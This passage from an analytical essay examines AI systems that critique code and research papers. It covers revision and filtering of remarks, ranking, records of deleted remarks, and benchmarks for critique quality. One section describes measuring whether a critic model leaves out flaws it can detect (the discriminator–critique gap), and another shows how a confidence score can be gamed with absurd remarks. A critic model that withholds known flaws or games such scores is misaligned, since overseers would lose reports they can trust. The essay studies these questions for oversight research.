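1. For each unsettled remark, it records the alleged fault, the place in the paper, the best evidence for and against, and what would settle the matter. It then keeps the remark, narrows it, merges it with another, or removes it because the paper refutes or already answers it. A remark can also stay unresolved.
2. It freezes the revised review and searches for missing problems in two ways. One search reads the paper without seeing the review, and the other looks for aspects of the paper that the review doesn't cover.
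3. It adds the valid new remarks and merges duplicates.
4. It decides whether to stop, continue with another round, or defer to a person because evidence or expertise is missing.

For example, a critique might include the remark that the authors used their test data to choose their model. The system checks the paper for how they chose the model and whether they consulted the test answers. It may find that they did nothing wrong but described the procedure unclearly, and narrow the remark to the unclear description.

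Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 271 papers they had not used to develop it. They counted a problem as major if resolving it could affect a principal claim, the meaning of a central result or the credibility of the main evaluation. EquiReview-R uses about three times as much computation as E3, so they also ran E3 with the same amount, using the extra for further searching but not for revising its earlier remarks.

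| System | Model calls per paper | Papers with a major omission | Papers with major unfounded criticism | Visible remarks per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | 8.0 | 14.4% | 15.5% | 17.6 |
| E3 with equal computation | 23.7 | 13.7% | 17.3% | 21.9 |
| EquiReview-R | 23.5 | 12.5% | 8.1% | 12.9 |

"Unfounded" criticism here includes criticism that should have been much narrower. EquiReview-R nearly halved the share of papers with unfounded criticism, and omissions did not rise. E3's reviews got longer but no better founded when it was given equal computation without revision.

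Part of the improvement must come from having fewer remarks. If bad remarks were spread evenly, deleting remarks at random until 12.9 were left would have lowered the figure from 15.5% to about 12%. But random deletion would also have removed real problems, whereas EquiReview-R still covered 95.1% of a reference list of problems, compared with 95.4% for E3. In a separate test with planted flaws, EquiReview-R found 95.8% of the flaws and raised false concerns about 3.3% of the matching papers without the flaw. E3 with equal computation found 96.7% but raised false concerns about 10.8%.

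The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Removing the revision step raised major unfounded criticism to 14.2% of papers. Removing either of the two searches raised major omissions to about 17%.

Papers on which EquiReview-R stopped were also less likely to have a major omission. It stopped on 142 papers, eight of which (5.6%) had one. The published figures imply a rate of about 20% for the other 129, so a reader would have good reason to check those more closely.

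Two AI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, judged each item without knowing which system it came from, and a third, GPT-5.6 Sol, decided the 30.3% of cases where they disagreed. The first two agreed less about importance than about validity, but three quarters of the reduction in unfounded criticism came from items whose importance they agreed on. All three models belong to one family, so they may share mistakes. The results are good evidence that removing a quarter of a critique's remarks loses little of value. They don't show that overseers decide better afterwards, because no human made a decision using these reviews.

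### Filters that read one remark at a time

Many companies use a cheaper method, in which a second model reads each remark and decides whether to keep it. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind at ByteDance. One trained model looks for violations of 219 rules, and another gives a yes or no on whether to keep each resulting remark. The filter catches some plain mistakes, such as advice to remove an underscore from a variable name that had none. An AI judge scored the remarks with and without the filter.

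| Kind of problem | Precision without filter | Precision with filter | Recall without filter | Recall with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57.0% | 65.6% | 45.5% | 39.8% |
| Code defects | 53.9% | 68.9% | 43.7% | 33.8% |
| Maintainability and readability | 58.1% | 63.6% | 46.7% | 43.3% |

The filter removed 23% of the code defects the first model had found, but only 7% of the maintainability and readability problems. This is probably because a filter can confirm a spelling mistake from a single line, whereas a defect may depend on code elsewhere.

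*One note in three* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI models that checked reported errors in AI-written medical notes. The models confirmed 32.2% of reports of a wrong dose or measurement but only 5.2% of reports that text was under the wrong heading. A filter's instructions can determine whether a whole kind of remark reaches the reader. In a sample of the reports about misplaced text, models told to refute anything they could defensibly refute confirmed 4.3%, while a lenient reviewer confirmed 88.5%.

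*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how filtering remarks affects whether serious flaws are reported. The study used code changes that had caused losses at the video company Kuaishou (45 of them, judging by the published percentages). A Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters wrote remarks and scored each from 1 to 7 on whether it was a nitpick, whether the problem was real and how serious it was. The system deleted remarks that scored 4 or less on either of the first two questions, ranked the rest by seriousness and kept the top few. In another version, three reviewers wrote remarks, the system merged those that more than one had made, and a final check scored them again.

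| Stage | Costly faults reported | Irrelevant or wrong remarks |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, all remarks | 37.0% | 94.4% |
| After deleting nitpicks and unreal problems | 33.3% | 92.0% |
| Top ten | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Top five | 25.9% | 90.2% |
| Top three | 17.8% | 90.0% |
| Three reviewers, merged | 31.1% | 87.8% |
| Three reviewers, after the final check | 20.0% | 75.4% |

Showing the top three remarks instead of the top ten lost nearly half the faults and barely changed the share of bad remarks. The final check improved precision much more, but it reduced the faults reported from 14 to 9. These were 2024 models, and a newer one would probably rank remarks better. Still, the critic had found all five of the lost faults, and each had already cost the company money.

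Running the code can settle some questions that a filter model has to guess at. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a filter for critics that propose a fix with each objection. The filter runs the original program and the fixed one on the same tests and on extra generated inputs. If both pass and behave identically, it treats the fix as unnecessary and overturns the objection. It would delete the remark about 86400, because using a named constant doesn't change what the program does.

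However, if no test put both old and new files in the folder, the same filter could also delete the remark about the reversed comparison. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), which repeated the study, notes that a project's existing tests may not cover the behaviour that new code adds.

A check against the code can also be too narrow. *HalluJudge* (2026) tests whether a comment has a basis in the code under review, for about $0.009 per comment. Its verdicts matched developers' preferences 67% of the time on average. Such a check may catch a false alarm, but it passes nitpicks because they do have a basis in the code.

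Filters work best on narrow problems. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied 433 alarms of three kinds that a conventional code checker had raised at Tencent. Of these, 328 were false. Developers needed 10 to 20 minutes to check each alarm. A method combining language models with program analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept most of the real ones, for at most 12 cents an alarm.

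*Beyond Benchmarks* (Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on four sets of warnings that the models had not seen. Having models debate the warnings or vote on repeated answers mostly didn't help. The best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 across the sets, so a company should test a filter on its own code before trusting a published score.

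### Filters that learn from what readers ignore

A company can also train a filter on what its programmers did with earlier remarks. Atlassian trained a model on more than 53,000 comments, each labelled by whether the programmer changed the code, to predict whether a new comment would lead to a change. The company posts a comment only if its score passes a threshold, which the company chose by testing different values on different groups of users.

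This makes the filter good at predicting which remarks programmers will act on, but those aren't always the ones they should. If programmers overlooked serious remarks because they were buried among nitpicks, the filter learns to hide similar remarks, and programmers no longer see the flaws those remarks describe.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *ConceptRM*. Their data consisted of comments that programmers had accepted, rejected or ignored, and programmers under time pressure ignore many good comments. They trained six models, each with a different share of the ignored comments labelled as good, then used expert judgements to pick the combination of models that deleted the most poor comments for each good one lost. They used that combination to relabel all the data and trained the final filter on the result. One version classed 84% of the ignored comments as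 worth keeping.

Yu and colleagues tested the filter on 500 good and 500 poor comments about open-source code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, given only a prompt, deleted 71% of the poor comments but also 46% of the good ones. The much smaller trained filter deleted 42% of the poor comments and 9.6% of the good ones. Of the comments that remained, 65% were good after Claude's filtering and 61% were good after the trained filter was used. A company that compared only precision would choose Claude, which deleted 184 more good comments. Yu and colleagues argue that deleting a good comment is worse than keeping a poor one, because it may let a critical defect into the finished product.

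Uber combines several filters, described in *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025). A second model scores each comment, and the required score differs by language and type of problem. The system then merges similar comments and suppresses categories that programmers have tended to dislike, such as readability and minor logging changes. Engineers who rated comments called 75% of them useful, and the system counted 65% as addressed. The share addressed had reached 67% by 2026 (AI Engineer, 2026).

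Uber counts addressed comments generously. It runs the reviewer five more times on the finished code and treats a comment as addressed if none of the runs repeats it, so a false alarm that the reviewer raised only once would count. Suppressing whole categories of comments is also risky. If Uber's system had classed ChatGPT's comment about the wrong variable name in Certbot as a naming issue, it could have deleted the report of a real bug.

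ByteDance drops individual rules instead. If a rule's comments are usually correct but programmers seldom change the flagged code, the company considers retiring the rule. One programmer, for example, disliked a correct complaint about an unexplained number 100 in the code. During the weeks when ByteDance removed weak rules for Go, the share of comments followed by a code change rose from about 20% to 26.7%. This is a reasonable way to remove nitpicks, as long as nobody applies it to rules about rare but serious defects.

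### Ranking, grouping and details on request

A critic can put the serious remarks first and keep the others further down, so the reader can still find any that the critic misjudged. Anthropic's *Claude Security* rates the severity and confidence of each finding separately, while OpenAI's rule combines them. Separate ratings let a reader see that a warning is serious but uncertain, which a single score would not show.

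GitHub's approach to review comments has changed quickly. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2025) presented 80% more comments per pull request as an improvement. By March 2026, GitHub was saying that "Silence is better than noise". In May, GitHub (2026) added labels of high, medium or low severity and began to group similar comments, which helps when one criticism applies in many places. A suggestion about a variable name, for example, now appears once instead of at every occurrence. GitHub published no results on whether programmers then fixed more of the serious problems.

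A tool can deal with wordy remarks by hiding details until the reader asks for them, as long as the visible line states the consequence, such as "This deletes your newest backups". Anthropic's code reviewer checks its findings, ranks them by severity, and gives each one a collapsed explanation that the reader can open. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the reviewer, but this doesn't measure the effect of the layout.

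The little evidence on ranking is about how well models do it, and the results at Kuaishou are discouraging. When the costly fault was still among the reviewer's remarks after the first filter, it ranked in the top three only about half the time. But a reader who went on to the tenth remark would have found nearly all of these faults, which would have been impossible if the lower-ranked remarks had been deleted.

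In a survey of programmers reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 53% said that the comments were too verbose or complex at least half the time. Ranking and collapsing comments can help with verbosity without causing more issues to be missed, unless readers never open the hidden comments.

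### What happens to the deleted remarks

Any filter can delete serious remarks, so it has to help readers enough to make up for the loss. Suppose overseers act on 62% of the serious remarks in an unfiltered critique. Yu and colleagues' filter deleted 9.6% of good comments. If a filter deleted serious remarks at that rate, overseers would have to act on at least 69% of the remaining ones for it to do more good than harm. The final check at Kuaishou deleted 5 of 14 faults, and at that rate they would have to act on 96%. At Claude 4.5 Sonnet's deletion rate of 46%, even acting on every remaining remark wouldn't be enough.

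Teams can't count on a colleague to catch a problem if the filter removes the remark about it. In the data behind *CodeReviewBench* (2026), no other person commented after the AI review in 83.8% of pull requests.

A developer can limit the damage by keeping a record of deleted remarks. EquiReview-R does this, so an author or editor can see what it removed and on what evidence. It also never hides an unresolved remark about a serious problem just to shorten the review. About 4% of the initially unresolved remarks were still unresolved and potentially serious after revision, so keeping them adds little to the length.

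A record is useful only if somebody looks at it, but reading all of it would defeat the purpose of the filter. Researchers who use AI to sort large collections of documents solve this problem by sampling. For *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 excluded 2,067 of 2,245 papers from a literature review and recorded its reason for each exclusion. People then checked every paper it had kept and a sample of those it had excluded.

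*TensorBound* (2026) shows how to turn such a sample into an estimate. The researchers found 264 cases of one kind of software failure among the 780 reports that passed their initial filter, and four more in a sample of the 6,729 excluded reports. Scaling up the four to all the excluded reports gives about 45 missed cases, so the filter kept roughly 264 / (264 + 45), or 85%, of all cases. Because this estimate rests on only four cases, the number missed could plausibly be from 14 to 111, which puts the share kept between 70% and 95%.

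The same method would work for critiques, but it takes time. Suppose a filter deletes 10,000 remarks a month and 1% of them are serious. A random sample of 300 would contain about three serious remarks and have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Checking the sample at ten minutes per remark would take 50 hours. Concentrating on deleted remarks that claim a grave problem would be more efficient. If there were 1,000 of these and they included 80 of the 100 serious remarks, a sample of 300 would contain about 24 serious ones.

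The people checking the sample may also make mistakes. In the talk, Trębacz and colleagues reported that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge a comment on code that wasn't theirs. A sample also mainly shows how often the filter fails, so the owner of the backups still loses them unless the sample happens to include the missing remark.

The owner might check the record if the critique mentioned it. Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams could take a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Filtering makes a clean review harder to interpret, because the critic may have found nothing or the filter may have deleted everything. A line such as "4 remarks hidden, 1 about possible data loss" would take a few seconds to read and show the owner when to look further.

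## Measuring the quality of a critique

A developer who retrains a critic or filters its remarks needs to know whether the critiques have improved. According to the argument's fifth premise, the usual measures would not detect that overseers were missing serious flaws listed among the other remarks. Part of that premise follows from how the measures work, but whether critics with better scores also lead to better decisions is an empirical question.

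### Two critiques with the same recall

Suppose two critics review the backup function and make the same fourteen remarks: one about the reversed comparison, nine nitpicks and four false alarms. The first critic starts with the comparison and the second mentions it last.

| Measure | Serious flaw first | Serious flaw fourteenth |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the serious flaw | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 71% | 71% |
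| False alarms | 4 | 4 |
| 1 divided by the position of the serious remark | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Readers who reach it, if 10% give up after each remark | 100% | 25% |

Any score that counts remarks one at a time gives these two critiques the same result. Some researchers record where in a critique each remark appears. The FLAWS benchmark, for instance, reported separately how often the error appeared in a critic's first passage, first three passages and first ten. But the main scores of the code review benchmarks described below ignore position.

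### What the usual measures count

People's preferences between critiques could reflect the order of the remarks, but they also reflect everything else about the critiques. McAleese and colleagues compare a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim with one that raises only two quibbles. A single rating doesn't show how the rater weighed the bug, the false claim and the quibbles. Style also affects preferences, so they can make a critic look better than it is.

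Overlap with human reviews is a poor measure of a critique's quality because human reviewers seldom make the same criticisms. Kim and colleagues found that a second human reviewer also made about 26% of the first reviewer's criticisms, and a single AI reviewer made about 27% of them. A critic as good as a human reviewer would therefore have low recall when scored against any one reviewer. Final verdicts are no better as a measure, because in two experiments at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, a second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted.

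When researchers plant flaws, they know what the critic should find. But McAleese and colleagues' planted bugs were more severe on average, and harder for people to catch, than the bugs contractors had already noticed in ChatGPT's code. High recall on one kind does not guarantee high recall on the other. A flaw also counts as found if the critique mentions it anywhere.

A critic that objected to everything would also score well on recall alone, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* found that AI reviewers often reject correct code. Testing critics on work without flaws reveals this problem. Zhang and colleagues did so by using matching papers with and without a planted flaw. How far an overseer can trust an objection also depends on how common flaws are. For reviewers that also had to explain and fix the fault, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* estimates that 34.7%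 of rejections would be of correct code if one program in ten were defective, and 12.1% if three in ten were. Under a second set of labels for the same programs, the shares would be 59.2% and 27.3%, so the estimates depend heavily on who decides which programs are correct. Chance also affects the verdicts, since the reviewers accepted 28 of 167 correct programs they had rejected when they looked at them again.

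The share of remarks that developers act on varies widely with what counts as acting, as the adoption and resolution rates showed. This measure also works badly for buried flaws. *CodeReviewBench* treats a suggestion as useful if the developer later addressed the problem. Its precision is the share of a tool's suggestions that were useful, and its recall is the share of the problems developers addressed that the tool had pointed out. If a developer overlooks a correct warning about lost backups, the tool's precision falls as it would for a false alarm. Recall doesn't fall, because it counts only problems that developers addressed. Across 11 tools, precision still agreed fairly well with experts' judgements of the comments (a rank correlation of 0.69), so it is informative about a tool's average remark.

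AI judges make measuring the quality of a critique less work, but they disagree about absolute scores. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), three AI judges scored the same remarks from nine code reviewers. For every reviewer, GPT-5.4 rated the largest share of remarks as useful and DeepSeek V4 Flash rated the smallest, although the judges mostly agreed on which reviewers were better. Two critics' scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same judge. An AI judge that checks a critique against a list of known flaws also reads the whole critique, however long, and will find a remark near the end that a tired programmer would miss.

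### What raters agree on

In McAleese and colleagues' study, contractors agreed much more often on whether a critique mentioned a specified bug than on whether it contained nitpicks or covered all the severe problems. They also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. They disagreed most on poorly rated code taken straight from ChatGPT's training data, and agreed considerably more when the code contained a planted bug and they had a description of it.

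Measuring whether critiques catch a known bug is attractive to researchers because it needs the fewest ratings. Questions about noise are more relevant to whether flaws get buried in a critique, but raters answer them less reliably. Collecting more ratings would average out careless mistakes, but not a preference raters share for critiques that look thorough.

Saunders and colleagues found that two people comparing critiques of summaries agreed about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If one critique in each pair was better and the raters made independent mistakes at the same rate, each picked the better one about 85% of the time. That 85% figure is meaningless if the raters wanted different things from a critique.

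Experts have the same difficulty with code. When three developers labelled 60 remarks for *CR-Bench-v2*, their pairwise agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority label on 71.7% of the remarks.

### A test of decisions on competition code

McAleese and colleagues also tried to measure whether critiques led people to the right answer. They used hard problems in the style of programming competitions, where a set of tests shows whether a solution works. They sampled solutions from ChatGPT until they had pairs in which one passed and one failed. Contractors saw both solutions with an AI critique of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running any code.

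The critiques led to a small improvement, but it was within the noise. The researchers suspect this is because they spent far more computation on finding the solutions than on writing the critiques. A wrong solution that survives this kind of selection tends to be subtly wrong, and the critics could not spot the bugs.

So the critic probably missed flaws rather than burying them. It was also an early model, about the size of GPT-4, without the search that later lengthened CriticGPT's critiques. Still, the result is a reason to test whether critiques improve people's decisions rather than rely on success with planted bugs. Saunders and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that AI critiques helped people list more flaws but made no clear difference to which of two answers they chose.

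### Detecting a flaw and telling the reader

A critic might also leave out flaws that it can detect. Saunders and colleagues proposed a measure of this called the discriminator–critique gap.

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. The same model, trained to predict whether a person would find a flaw, gives each answer a score: its probability of "yes" divided by its combined probability of "yes" and "no". The researchers keep the answer less likely to have a flaw.
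3. Separately, the model writes critiques of both answers. People judge whether the criticisms are valid and how severe they are, and the researchers keep the answer with the less severe valid criticism.
4. People judge the quality of the answers kept in the second and third steps. The gap is the first result minus the second.

One measure of quality is how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model. Choosing between two answers at random gives 50%, and choosing perfectly gives 75%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answers chosen by the detector win 65% of the time and answers chosen using the critiques win 58%. The seven-point gap would suggest that the model could detect some poor answers without giving a person a convincing reason.

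The gap was positive for summaries and a logic puzzle, and negative for addition and reading comprehension questions. For summaries, it stayed about the same as models grew, so larger models did not get better at putting into words what they could detect.

The gap is an imperfect guide to what a model is holding back. A detector might recognise the writing style of a labeller who often makes mistakes and mark down the summary without finding a flaw in it. Conversely, people throw out invalid criticisms before they count, so a critic can gain by guessing, which can make the gap negative. The method also has people check the criticisms directly, so it doesn't show whether an overseer would have noticed them in a long critique.

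McAleese and colleagues trained detectors to tell whether a contractor had planted a bug in a program. Larger detectors did better, but their scores were of little use for predicting how well critics would do. Critics caught the planted bug about 54% of the time even in the tenth of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong. A detector that misses bugs the critic finds can't measure everything the model knows, and the researchers left this gap to future work.

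Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, test the two abilities more directly. Their datasets contain long solutions that experts have marked as correct or flawed, with notes on the actual errors. A model has to say whether a solution is flawed and identify the error. These are the best results on five of the sets, from models released in 2024 and 2025:

| Material | Correct or flawed (F1) | Names the actual error | Comparison for naming the error |
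|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | 79% (o3, shown the correct solution) |
| Mathematics and science theorems | 0.87 | 87% | 91% (o3, shown the correct solution) |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 77% | 60% (human experts) |
| Arguments with the right verdict but the wrong reasons | – | 40% | 26% (human experts) |

On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at spotting flawed solutions but worse at naming the errors. The last row is the closest to a bad critique. An overseer who rejects the backup function because of its variable names is right to reject it, but the function will still delete the wrong files when it is resubmitted. Both models and people were bad at noticing when an argument had gone wrong in this way, though the experts' low score may be partly because the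 errors were open to interpretation.

### Benchmarks that penalise noise

Kim and colleagues turned their expert ratings into PeerReview Bench, which uses 78 of the papers. The earlier figures on limits of five and fifteen remarks come from this benchmark. Precision is the share of an AI reviewer's remarks that the AI judge gives full marks, and recall is the share of the human reviewers' best points that the AI reviewer also raises. The final score is F1, or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

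| AI reviewer | Remarks allowed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 75% | 38% | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 71% | 39% | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 77% | 35% | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 94% | 27% | 41.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 60% | 14% | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 95% | 42% | 58.6 |

With a limit of five remarks, GPT-5.4 came tenth of twelve models. With a limit of fifteen, it scored higher than any of the others had with five. The others might also have gained from a higher limit, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is the best reviewer. But a ranking that depends so much on the number of remarks allowed is a weak basis for choosing one. The prompt also asks for the most important remark first, but the score doesn't measure whether the reviewer complied.

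For code review, Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, subtracts points for several kinds of noise. The score for a pull request is

0.40 × recall + 0.25 × precision + 0.15 × closeness to the human remarks + 0.10 × actionability + 0.05 × efficiency − 0.25 × fabricated share − 0.15 × redundancy − 0.10 × excess,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The excess term applies only when more than 70% of the remarks are true but match nothing the human reviewers raised. A critic can therefore add a good many accurate nitpicks before that penalty begins. Raising recall by 25 points adds 0.10 to the score, which would pay for a rise of 40 points in the share of fabricated remarks if nothing else changed.

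Given only the changes and a summary, the eight models tested found 21% to 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were practically tied, scoring 0.153 and 0.152. But 35% of Haiku's remarks were fabricated, compared with 23% of Sonnet's, and an overseer would surely notice the difference. Every pull request in the benchmark had at least two substantive human comments, so it does not test how a critic responds to clean work.

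*CR-Bench-v2* separately reports how often a reviewer finds the one known defect in each of 174 pull requests and what share of its remarks are useful. The best systems found about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found only 8.1% of them, although 78.0% of its remarks were useful. Stylistic improvements count as useful, so a critic could score high on usefulness by making only accurate nitpicks. The share of defects found is not enough on its own either. When GPT-5 mini revised its own reviews, it found about as many defects as GPT-5.2 (33.7% against 33.0%), but its share of useful remarks was 17 percentage points lower.

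The new version also reverses an earlier result. In the first CR-Bench, Pereira and colleagues found that telling a critic to look again for missed bugs made its reviews noisier. In the second version, on the same 174 defects, letting critics revise their reviews raised both detection and usefulness for all four models tested. The difference may come from changes in the judging or in the instructions for the second look. Either way, there is now less reason to believe that pressing a critic for more bugs produces noise, or to trust any measure of noise that relies on one judge.

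*CodeReviewBench* covers far more work, with over 500,000 scored pull requests. In the month to April 20, 2026, Cubic had the highest precision (75.5%) and CodeRabbit the highest recall (49.9%). Ten of the 15 tools made the top five on at least one of five scores, so most companies could cite a score on which their product ranked well. Two of the researchers work for companies whose tools appear in the ranking.

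The researchers also tested tools against a fixed list of 136 problems in 50 pull requests. The tools' F1 rankings on the two tests were unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), partly because the fixed list was incomplete. It omitted 41 concerns, each raised independently by at least three tools. Correctly reporting one of these would have lowered a tool's precision.

### Measures that would reveal a buried flaw

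A developer could find most buried flaws with six measures, each of which covers a weakness in the others.

| Measure | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recall weighted by severity | An expert rating of each known flaw | Experts disagree about severity |
| False alarms on clean work | Work that has passed a very thorough check | "Clean" work may contain a flaw nobody noticed |
| Position of the most serious remark | Almost nothing once someone has matched remarks to flaws | Assumes that people read from the top |
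| Discrimination of stated confidence | A verdict on several hundred remarks | A critic can improve its score with absurd remarks |
| Reading time | A timer during a study with overseers | A careless reader is also fast |
| Overseer's accuracy with and without the critique | Hundreds of hours of paid work | Applies only to similar overseers and workloads |

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) offers one set of severity weights: 4 for a critical flaw, 2 for high, 1 for medium and 0.5 for low. Suppose a program has one critical flaw and four low ones. A critic that finds only the four low ones has an ordinary recall of 80% but a weighted recall of 33% (2/6). A critic that finds only the critical one has an ordinary recall of 20% but a weighted recall of 67% (4/6). The experts have to assign the weights, because a critic that rated its own findings could inflate their severity.

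The position of a remark is a less meaningful measure when a tool attaches remarks to lines of code, because the programmer then reads them in the order of the file. Position also doesn't account for hedging, since a serious remark can come first and still be so hedged that nobody believes it.

The measure of confidence is easy to game. Critic A in the earlier example gave all ten of its remarks a 40% chance of being right, so its AUROC was 0.50. If it added ten absurd remarks, each with a 1% chance of being right, its AUROC would rise to 0.81, slightly above critic B's 0.79. The reader would have twice as much to read and still wouldn't know which of the original ten to check. Developers should therefore report this measure alongside the number of remarks and the reading time.

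The overseer's accuracy matters most, because the other five measures only help to explain it. A developer can measure it by adding a group of overseers who get the work without a critique to the experiment proposed earlier. Suppose that overseers without critiques catch 50% of the flawed programs and approve 90% of the sound ones, while overseers with long critiques catch 70% and approve 70%. Both groups average 70%, but a study that counted only the flaws caught would show a large improvement.

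The effect of AI assistance on reviewers' accuracy and speed can be measured. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people who checked court filings with and without an AI assistant. The assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by about a quarter. Because accuracy rose, the reviewers were not faster just because they were careless.

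Measures of critique quality should cover what overseers do as well as what they think of the critiques. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts saw an AI's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts tended to agree less with the planted errors than with correct assessments (an AUROC of 0.77), but they rarely changed their own ratings and adopted the AI's view in only 16% of the cases where it was correct. A questionnaire about the assessments would not have shown how little they influenced the experts.

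A direct test of the fifth premise would rank several critics by their usual scores and again by their overseers' decisions, but no published study appears to have done this. At the earlier estimate of about 330 hours for each version of a critique, testing ten critics would take 3,300 hours, and the result might still be imprecise. *CodeReviewBench* ranked 11 tools by precision, once using developers' actions and once using a fixed list of problems, and the correlation between the two rankings had a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.94. A smaller study could compare overseers' decisions for two critics with equal recall, one that puts serious remarks first and one that scatters them among nitpicks. This would take about 670 hours, and a clear difference would show that recall is not enough for choosing between critics.
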